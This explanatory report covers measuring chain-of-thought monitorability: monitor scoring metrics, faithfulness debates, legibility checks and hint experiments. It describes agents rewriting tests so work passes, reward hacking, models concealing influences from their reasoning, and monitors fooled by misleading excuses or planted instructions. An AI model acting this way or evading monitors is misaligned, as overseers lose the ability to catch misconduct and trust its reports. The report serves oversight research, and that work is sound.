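# Measuring whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored, and what could replace it

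## Why overseers read a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). Developers adopted it because it improves answers on hard problems, but the people who oversee AI systems can also read it. If a model is about to cheat on a task, it may write its plan in ordinary English before acting on it.

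People cannot read all of this text. AI companies, outside testers and governments therefore use other AI models as monitors, as the evaluation group METR notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). How well this works depends on what researchers call monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about the behaviour of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser.

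### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get the next token, the computer runs all the text so far through a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform long lists of numbers. This run, called a forward pass, ends with the network assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

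Activations are the numbers the model computes as it runs. They hold whatever it has worked out so far, but people can't read them the way they read a sentence.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which each layer computes its results from those of the layer below, at the current and earlier positions in the text. A high layer's results can therefore reach a lower layer only through the token the model writes, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass.

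The number of layers in a network limits how many dependent steps it can carry out without writing. A network with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layer-steps in a row before it has to produce a token, however long the prompt. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working before answering, the limit rises to roughly 100,000 steps. The CoT serves as working memory, like the paper a person uses for long division.

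### How training produces a long chain of thought

In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, which is why it reasons in human language. Users then found that such a model solved more problems if they asked it to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make the kind of text that led to high scores more likely.

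R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clear example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer matched the correct one, whether the code ran, and whether the format was right. R1-Zero learned to reason well without any human-written reasoning to copy, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. To build the successor, R1, the company collected thousands of examples with a conversational, human style of thinking, then ran further RL that also rewarded sticking to one language.

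These rewards matter for oversight because the scoring program checks the answer and ignores the reasoning behind it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from the leading AI companies, universities and safety institutes, observes that training therefore shapes the CoT, like the activations, only through its contribution to a good result. Developers may penalise a model for final answers that show an intent to misbehave, but if they don't penalise such intent in the reasoning, it can still appear there. An ordinary chatbot's step-by-step text is less trustworthy in this respect because its developers have trained everything it writes to look helpful and harmless.

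The same freedom has a cost. A reward for correct answers gives the model no reason to stay readable, as R1-Zero showed early on.

### What a monitor sees

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a record of an AI agent's work and judges whether some property holds, such as whether the agent cheated. If the monitor flags a case, the surrounding software can block the action, replace it with a safer one, or pass it to a person for review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions (tool calls and outputs), its chain of thought (CoT), or both. These three monitor scopes are called action-only, CoT-only and full-context.

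Suppose a calendar program computes some dates wrongly and fails an automatic test, and a company tells a coding agent to repair the program until the test passes. After several unsuccessful repairs, the agent edits the test file, replacing the expected date with the wrong date that the program returns, and the test passes. Delaney, Guest and Araujo report in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that researchers have already seen AI models cheat this way in experiments.

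The agent's final message might read "The test now passes." That is true, and it tells an overseer nothing about the cheat.

The record of actions is more useful, since it shows the edit to the test file. But programmers also edit tests for good reasons, such as correcting mistakes in them. A monitor that reads only actions can detect that the expected date changed but has to infer why. In a long job, the change may also be one of hundreds.

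The CoT can show why the model edited the test. It might contain a line such as "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the expected value." Because that line comes before the edit, a monitor reading along has a chance to stop it. Or the CoT might contain a calculation showing that the program was right and the test was wrong, in which case the edit is honest and the monitor can allow it. Access to the reasoning can therefore help a monitor catch more cheating and clear more honest work.

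A monitor that reads only the chain of thought cannot tell whether the agent carried out what it wrote. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of hacking tests with explicit rules, some models wrote about whether an action would count as cheating and then refrained, while others wrote much the same and took the action. AISI's monitor for that study read reasoning and actions together.

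Suppose the company wants to compare monitors. It runs its agent on 100 repair jobs, then checks every job by hand and finds that the agent cheated in 20 and worked honestly in 80.

| | Monitor flagged the job | Monitor did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated (20 jobs) | 15 | 5 |
| Agent was honest (80 jobs) | 8 | 72 |

The monitor flagged 15 of the 20 real cheats, so its recall, or true positive rate, is 75%. It left alone 72 of the 80 honest jobs, so its true negative rate is 90%. The other 8 honest jobs are false alarms. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every job has a recall of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. OpenAI therefore scores monitors by the product of the two rates, called g-mean². How often the agent cheats also matters in practice. With 20 cheats in 10,000 jobs, the same rates would yield 15 caught cheats and 998 false alarms.

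### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, which differ considerably in strength, to expect incriminating reasoning to appear in the CoT. A model cannot do some tasks without writing its reasoning down (necessity). On other tasks, it could manage without writing but tends to write its reasoning openly anyway (propensity).

The argument from necessity is that a Transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps without writing, so in longer sequences it must pass intermediate results through the text. Pretraining on human writing strongly inclines the model to use words in their normal meanings, so people can by default understand those results. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property. They add that the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers or sabotaging research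 unnoticed, probably require planning and therefore long reasoning.

If all of this held, it would almost guarantee that a model wrote down its plan, even with a strong incentive to hide it, because the model could not carry out the plan without written reasoning. The CoT would not have to be fully faithful, that is, an accurate account of the process that produced the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires only that the model be unable to reason about dangerous capabilities without the monitor catching it, so unwritten reasoning on harmless matters would be acceptable.

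Each step of this argument can fail, however. Developers can change the architecture so that more sequential computation happens in the activations, which raises the ceiling. A model can also come to use words with private meanings that no reader can decode. Korbak and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes more firmly that CoT monitoring will fail to catch harms that need no complex reasoning.

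The calendar agent belongs in that last category. Replacing one date in a test file takes hardly any thought, and a capable model could do it without writing out its reasoning first. The need to reason in writing therefore gives overseers no protection here. It would give them some if the agent had to hide a flaw across a dozen files while passing every test and satisfying every human reviewer.

Even when a task is hard enough that the model needs a CoT to answer it, the part of the reasoning that an overseer cares about may not pass through the CoT. Korbak and colleagues allow for this possibility, and Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues demonstrated it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They gave language models a difficult medical diagnosis task and kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis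 without a CoT. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the CoTs almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain this result in terms of forward passes. A model may need many written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, so it needs the writing for the diagnosis but not for using the age. Similarly, the coding agent might need pages of reasoning to understand the calendar program and none to decide to edit the test. The experiments used open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and a patient's sex is much simpler to process than a plan for sabotage. Bürger and colleagues expect the CoT to become monitorable for a property once processing that property takes enough consecutive forward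 passes. The result therefore narrows the argument from necessity without overturning it. The argument holds only when the misbehaviour itself, and not just the task around it, is too hard to do without written reasoning.

### The argument from propensity

In practice, models often write down things they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning that contained phrases as plain as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Korbak said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when told to. A monitor for the calendar agent relies on this tendency.

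A monitor that relies on propensity can catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it isn't guaranteed to. A clean CoT is much weaker evidence than a confession, since the model may have done the relevant reasoning in its activations. Korbak and colleagues warn against treating the absence of suspicious text as proof of good conduct.

Training can also change a model's habits. A penalty on long reasoning may lead a model to skip the steps that an overseer most wants to see. A penalty on objectionable content in the CoT may remove that content without changing the behaviour. Even training that looks only at final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same network weights produce both. A model that has information about the monitor might also learn to write reasoning that the monitor won't flag. Sometimes reasoning is missing for a more ordinary reason. AISI found that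 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating, because the amount it writes varies from one action to the next.

Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. If a monitor catches 95% of agents that tamper with easy tests, that result mostly reflects the agents' habit of writing out their reasoning, rather than a need to. One could infer little from it about an agent that had both the ability and the incentive to leave its reasoning unwritten.

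Researchers now track necessity and propensity separately. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much a model can do without a CoT, which bears on necessity, and how well it can control what its CoT contains, which bears on propensity. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but, based on them, expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's disclosure that monitorability has already undergone "a substantial decrease" in one released model, GPT-6 Astra.

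Does the written reasoning of current models still let a monitor predict what they do? If it does not, or soon will not, what could replace it?

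## What a monitorability score measures

Showing that a model has become harder to monitor requires a way to score monitoring. Every monitorability score comes from a test in which one monitor reads one model's reasoning on a set of tasks and looks for one property, such as cheating. Changing the monitor, the model, the tasks or the property can change the score.

Suppose the calendar agent writes, "The expected date looks stale, so I'll bring it into line with the output." A weak monitor may take this for routine maintenance, while a stronger one may notice that the agent never worked out which date was right, and flag the job. The stronger monitor has higher recall even though the agent and its text are the same. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats monitorability as depending on both the model and the monitor's set-up.

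A monitorability score also depends on which property the monitor is meant to detect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines models trained with a faulty reward that reinforces reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Suppose such a model reasons about exploiting the reward but then does the task properly, and the monitor flags the run. The flag is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to predict hacking, but correct if it is meant to detect whether training used the faulty reward.

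Monitorability scores also vary with the task. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested two small reasoning models on mathematics, code, science and general questions, and found consistently lower scores on harder tasks. This does not necessarily conflict with the idea that hard tasks require models to write out their reasoning, because most of the tests measured whether the CoT revealed the influence of a hint, and a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard.

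Xiong and colleagues nevertheless call monitorability an intrinsic property of the model, independent of what the monitor can do. They have some evidence for this, since scores on science, code and general questions tended to rise and fall together during training. But most of their scores came from a single monitor, so they cannot show how much a different monitor would have changed the scores.

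### From two error rates to one score

Write r for a monitor's recall and s for its true negative rate. The ordinary average of the two, (r + s)/2, gives 0.5 to a monitor that flags everything, which is too generous. The geometric mean, √(r × s), falls to zero when either rate does. Squaring it removes the root and leaves the score that OpenAI uses:

g-mean² = r × s

The product of recall and true negative rate, g-mean², is the probability that the monitor correctly judges both a randomly chosen bad run and a randomly chosen harmless run. With a recall of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.90, it is 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags none also scores 0. Flagging runs by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest score possible from flagging at random.

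A monitor that scores below 0.25 can still be useful. For example, one that catches a fifth of bad runs and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20.

Two monitors with the same score can also be very different to use. A monitor with a recall of 0.727 and a true negative rate of 0.99 also scores 0.72. Suppose a company runs its agent 100,000 times and one run in 1,000 is bad.

| | First monitor | Second monitor |
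|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| True negative rate | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Bad runs caught, out of 100 | 80 | about 73 |
| False alarms, out of 99,900 harmless runs | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.8% | about 7% |

The company's reviewers would have to read about 10,000 transcripts to find 80 bad runs with the first monitor, and about 1,070 to find 73 with the second. Most companies would prefer the second, but finding seven more bad runs might justify the extra reading if a single missed run could be disastrous.

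Recall and the true negative rate don't depend on how common bad runs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. A test needs many bad runs to estimate recall, and bad runs may be far rarer in ordinary use. Because of this base-rate problem, a monitor that scores well on the test can still raise mostly false alarms in deployment. G-mean² also doesn't reflect how serious the missed cases were, since a trivial shortcut and an act of sabotage each count as one bad run.

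Reporting recall alone leaves out even more. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses the recall of a CoT-only monitor to measure CoT monitorability. Readers would also need the true negative rate to know whether the monitor achieved its recall by flagging indiscriminately.

### Scoring when no one can label the runs

The calculation so far assumes that someone knows which runs were bad. But in many tests, researchers plant an influence, such as a hint at the answer, and ask the monitor whether it affected the model. They can't label individual runs, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint.

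Suppose a model gives a particular answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 runs with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 80 answers, or 75%, though no one can tell which 60. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, OpenAI's method assumes in the monitor's favor that all 48 are among the 60. It divides 48 by 60 to get a recall of 0.80, and caps recall at 1 in case the monitor flags more than 60.

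That figure assumes that every flag landed on an answer the hint had caused. At worst, 20 of the flags landed on the answers the model would have given anyway. That leaves 28 correct flags out of 60, a recall of 0.47. Fu and colleagues proved that the true figure always lies between two such limits. If t is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and R is the share that the hint must have caused, then

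max(0, (t + R − 1)/R) ≤ true recall ≤ min(1, t/R)

The gap closes if the hinted answer is one the model never gives without the hint, because R is then 1 and the two limits are equal. Running the test more often does not necessarily close it.

The gap between the upper and lower limits can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, additional training raised a small Qwen model's score by 12.45 points when they used the upper limit, which is the usual score, but lowered it by 6.22 points when they used the lower limit.

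Harmless runs also come in two kinds here, those without the hint and those in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer. The full score multiplies the upper limit on recall by the geometric mean of the true negative rates for the two kinds. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that they are counted separately because a monitor should not score well merely by flagging nothing when there is no hint to find.

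Published breakdowns show that the parts of g-mean² can behave very differently. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, both true negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so differences in g-mean² came mostly from recall. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared subtle nudges with explicit instructions to act on the nudge. In three settings, the explicit version raised the monitor's detection rate by 46, 11 and 42 points, but g-mean² by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. Models that declined to follow an explicit instruction still discussed it in their reasoning, and the monitor counted that discussion as influence. In a fourth setting, about 99% of the models' answers switched, which left only 15 cases to estimate one of the true negative rates from.

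### What a perfect monitor could learn

A low score may mean that the reasoning lacks the needed information, or that the monitor failed to use it. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, offers a way to separate these possibilities. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent cheats on half its jobs and its CoT always reveals which ones, reading the CoT removes all uncertainty about whether it cheated, so the mutual information is one bit. It is zero if the agent writes the same text whether or not it cheats.

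Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use this quantity to work out how much a CoT could help a perfect monitor. In their model, a prompt X leads to a CoT Z, the prompt and CoT together lead to an output O, and the property of interest Y depends only on the prompt and output. The perfect monitor knows how likely each output is after each CoT. Its uplift, δ, is its accuracy when it reads both prompt and CoT minus its accuracy when it reads the prompt alone. They prove that

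0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the property and the CoT for a reader who already knows the prompt. If the CoT adds no information about the property, even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reading it.

The information that the CoT shares with the output as a whole splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. Neither can be negative, so the total is above zero whenever the first part is. The CoT can help a monitor only if the first part is above zero, so monitorability requires nonzero mutual information between CoT and output.

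It is not sufficient, because the total may consist entirely of the second part. The calendar agent's CoT might let a reader predict exactly which functions the agent will rewrite but give no clue whether it will also edit the test.

In the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues, a necessary CoT similarly left out the influence of the patient's sex. Earlier monitoring failures might have occurred because the CoT merely rationalised an answer the model already had, but the experiment rules out that explanation here. The theorem does not strictly cover this result, because the influence of the patient's sex is a fact about how the model reached its output, not a property of the output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis extends to such facts.

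The theorem is also of limited use to an overseer looking for rare misbehaviour, because it measures uplift in accuracy. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that calls every run harmless is already 99.9% accurate, so the uplift cannot exceed 0.1 percentage points. If a CoT raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.1% to 10%, the run would be well worth a reviewer's time, but accuracy would not improve, because the monitor's best guess would still be "harmless".

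Real monitors are less accurate than the perfect one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two errors. The information gap arises when the monitor fails to predict what the agent will do after a given piece of reasoning, perhaps because the agent uses words in a private sense. Elicitation error arises when the monitor fails to recognise the property even in an output it has predicted correctly. A monitor might foresee the edit to the test file but have such vague instructions that it does not count the edit as cheating. Anwar and colleagues measure each error by how far the monitor's probabilities are from the true ones. If the two errors sum to ε, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below that of the perfect monitor.

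The two errors have different remedies. A developer can narrow the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and behaviour, or close it by using a copy of the agent as the monitor. Elicitation error can be reduced with a more capable monitor, more computation per verdict, or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger error for now, because current models have little ability to reason in hidden codes. They cite monitors that accepted misleading excuses or followed instructions planted in the text they were reading.

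This analysis is compatible with both views of whether monitorability is intrinsic. The highest accuracy any monitor could reach depends on the model, the task and the property being monitored. A test shows how close a particular monitor comes to that limit. Switching to a stronger monitor can raise the score, but it doesn't change the limit. The argument is theoretical, and the main experiments by Anwar and colleagues used only one monitor model. Still, the argument suggests a practical check for when a new model scores lower than its predecessor. A developer can run a stronger monitor on the same transcripts. If the score recovered, that would mean the information was still in the text.

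The same analysis explains why, in earlier experiments, monitors that read the CoT sometimes beat monitors that read the output. A perfect output monitor could never do worse, since the output determines whether the property holds. But a real monitor may have trouble finding a cheat in hundreds of lines of code, while the CoT describes it in a sentence.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness depends on how accurately the text reflects the process behind it, while monitorability also depends on the reader. An agent might decide in its activations to cheat, yet write, "I'm short of time, so I'll change the test," when time did not affect its decision. The stated reason would be false, but a monitor could still catch the cheating. Conversely, a model might describe its reasoning accurately, but in mathematics too advanced for the monitor to follow.

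Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for real examples in both directions. In their first study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model examined computer code for security flaws. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, to detect when the model's reasoning identified a flaw. When they neutralised the component of the activations that the probe relied on, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random components. This modest difference (p = 0.051) is some evidence that the reasoning step in the text corresponds to something the model used.

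Monitoring still failed. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the CoT, the model's answer and a correct reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grader, so the task was feasible but the jury was not good enough at it.

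In the second study, the prompt stated that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor saw 22 cases and correctly identified every one in which the model had switched to that answer. But seven attempts to find where in the network the endorsement took effect all failed, so the researchers could not verify that the CoT was faithful to how the model worked. These failures do not show that it was unfaithful.

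Li and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of the perfect score. A rule that looked only at the final answer also got all 22 cases right, so the test gives no evidence that the CoT helped. A monitorability result needs a comparison with how well a monitor could do without the CoT.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) think people trust these texts far too much. They argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a CoT is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They want the reasoning to be sound, the answer to depend on it, and the text to disclose every relevant cause. They describe a model that calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction. They suspect that such omissions follow from the Transformer's design, because the network works along many paths at once and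 a line of prose can follow only one.

By one estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The worry is that a doctor will trust a diagnosis because the written reasoning sounds right, when the model relied on something else.

The usual reply is that a monitor needs to predict behaviour, which takes less than a full explanation. A reader who cannot tell where the 13 came from can still predict that the model will get the triangle right. People can also check a monitor's predictions against the agent's actions without understanding the network. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the CoT holds enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR considers consistent faithfulness "a very high bar" that most safety analyses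 might not require, and compares the CoT to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning.

Researchers also dispute the evidence for unfaithfulness. Many studies call a CoT unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that such a CoT may only be incomplete, since any short text must compress what the network did. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the CoTs that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The result also depends on the judge. Young (2026) applied three different classifiers to the same 10,276 CoTs from 12 open models and concluded that faithfulness, as researchers measure it, is not an objective property of a model.

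Barez and colleagues anticipated the argument from usefulness and answered that a helpful explanation can mask biases that appear only when someone examines the actual computation. This objection to monitoring is serious when the explanation omits the factor the monitor is looking for, as with the patient's sex. Otherwise, the argument from usefulness seems right. A monitor for test tampering, for example, needs only the part of the explanation about the test. However, a monitor's record of correct predictions supports trusting it only in cases like those it has faced, and a model with a new reason to hide something may be a different case.

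### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a check that developers can run on existing transcripts, which takes less work than testing monitors against known misbehaviour. It scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how well a typical person could follow the text unaided, in the language of the original question. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text.

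A second language model assigns the marks. Its instructions define each level and give worked examples, including several possible CoTs for a question about a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4.

| CoT for an English question | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full working from Pythagoras's theorem, in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full working in German | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
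| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| The numbers scattered through a story about clouds | 2 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The grader scores only correct answers to hard problems, because easy problems might not need a chain of thought, and wrong answers often come with muddled reasoning that reflects a lack of ability more than a lack of openness. False starts don't lower the score as long as the necessary reasoning appears somewhere.

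Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by damaging good CoTs. Rewriting them in an invented language or an encoded form cut legibility to half marks or less, and removing reasoning steps lowered coverage. They then scored five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100% of full marks, and coverage from 95% to 99%. The scores depended somewhat on the grader. Legibility for Qwen3 235B fell from 97% to 94% when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

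These scores are useful as an early warning because they start high. If a change in training or architecture makes a model's reasoning terse or strange, the scores should drop visibly. They may well drop before monitoring fails, since an AI monitor might still understand text that an ordinary reader cannot.

But the check gives the model no reason to hide anything, so it is not a stress test. It also has a loophole on multiple-choice questions, where a CoT that openly claims a random guess gets full marks for coverage. A model could therefore work out the answer silently and pretend to have guessed. Emmons and colleagues accept this loophole to avoid false alarms, and they advise developers not to train models on the scores.

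Anwar and colleagues later applied the same rubric to small Qwen models that had learned to exploit loopholes in their tasks. On a coding task, legibility was a perfect 4.0 while coverage was only 0.8, so legibility alone would not have revealed the problem. Coverage could also be misleading. On a mathematics task, rewarding the model for passing its monitor raised average coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 while the monitor became less accurate. The model had learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then give an answer that exploited the loophole.

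## Experiments that plant a known influence or edit the reasoning

An overseer usually cannot tell from a model's answer alone what caused it, so researchers supply a cause themselves. In a hint experiment, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with one detail added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches from C to B, the remark probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the second CoT mentions the remark. The disclosure rate is the share of changed answers for which the CoT mentions the added detail.

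### What hint experiments have found

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version of this experiment in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, as Barez and colleagues recount. They used a pattern in the prompt as the cue, always putting the correct option in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step text justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

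Those models were ordinary chatbots. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open models from nine families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. For the five hints that added text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and a Claude Sonnet 4 judge classified the CoT as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation, but the rate depended heavily on the type of hint.

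| What the hint told the model | Changed answers | Disclosed in the CoT |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

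Models disclosed hints involving social pressure least often and hints involving rule-breaking most often. This is mildly reassuring because overseers worry more about rule-breaking, but those hints described the rule-breaking in plain words that a model could easily repeat.

Young's disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, updates to the model and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as much as on the model. It may also depend on how much computation the model can use, since Zaman and Srivastava found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed more computation.

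The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. A rough keyword search by Young found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers.

Agents also encounter influences outside the user's message, in e-mails, documents and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models contested questions and gave them a cue to the user's leaning. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as e-mails, from which the model had to infer them. The CoT counted as disclosure only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user;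 mentioning the user's views was not enough.

All 15 models disclosed the cue less when it came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The share of answers that followed the user's preference without disclosing it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference appeared in a tool result than when it appeared in a user message. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

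Gema and colleagues then gave transcripts from the largest model in each family to a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen influenced answer above a randomly chosen uninfluenced one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the reasoning included, the monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to its score when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, scored slightly higher with the reasoning in every condition.

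A model told to hide an influence can be easier to catch than one that picks it up without being told to. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, by Duzan and Stickland, tested seven reasoning models on everyday choices such as which flight to book. When the user told the model to act on a detail and hide that it had, the monitor detected 62% of the changed choices, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. When the user mentioned the same detail in passing, the monitor detected 16%. Adding routine instructions, like those a developer might add to keep a model on topic, reduced detection to 5%, while the detail still changed almost as many choices.

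The results were very different when the models chose a software library for a programming task. The monitor detected 93% of the changes after a passing mention and 94% after an explicit instruction. In both settings, the researchers told the monitor which detail to look for, an advantage it would lack in practice.

Hint experiments can show that a cue caused a change, because the researchers control whether the model sees it, but they show this only for that cue in that setting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that such tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. Most also ask for a single short answer. The experiment by Gema and colleagues included tool calls, but the researchers had written them into the transcript. An agent that works for hours meets many possible influences and may act on goals that nobody planted, so a disclosure rate from short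 questions is weak evidence about what its CoT would reveal.

Omissions also occur without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that some models answered "yes" when asked whether X was greater than Y and also when asked whether Y was greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer.

### Telling an influence from chance

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Young turned off this randomness and ran each prompt once. But even a trivial change of wording can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided, so some of the 10,276 switches may have had little to do with what the hint said.

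One precaution is to make it rare for the model's answer to match the hint by accident. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and its hints point to wrong answers. The questions are open-ended, so a random guess would seldom match the hint.

A more thorough method is to run each question many times. If p₁ is the share of runs that give the hinted answer with the cue, and p₀ is the share without it, then the effect of the cue is

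TE = p₁ − p₀

where TE stands for total effect. OpenAI uses 30 runs with the cue and 30 without. That still leaves a lot of noise. If a cue has no effect on a question, the estimate will nevertheless come out above zero about half the time. OpenAI's original method kept every question with an estimate above zero. On many of those questions the monitor had no influence to find, yet the scoring formula assumed that there was one and treated the monitor's silence as a miss.

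Researchers can try to remedy this by keeping only the questions with a large estimated effect, but they will tend to overestimate the cue's effect if they use the same runs to choose the questions and to score them. Some questions pass only because chance made the cue's effect look larger in those runs. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-fit filtering, the solution OpenAI released in April 2026. It uses separate runs for the two jobs.

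1. Split the runs for each question at random, with 18 of each 30 for selection and 12 for scoring.
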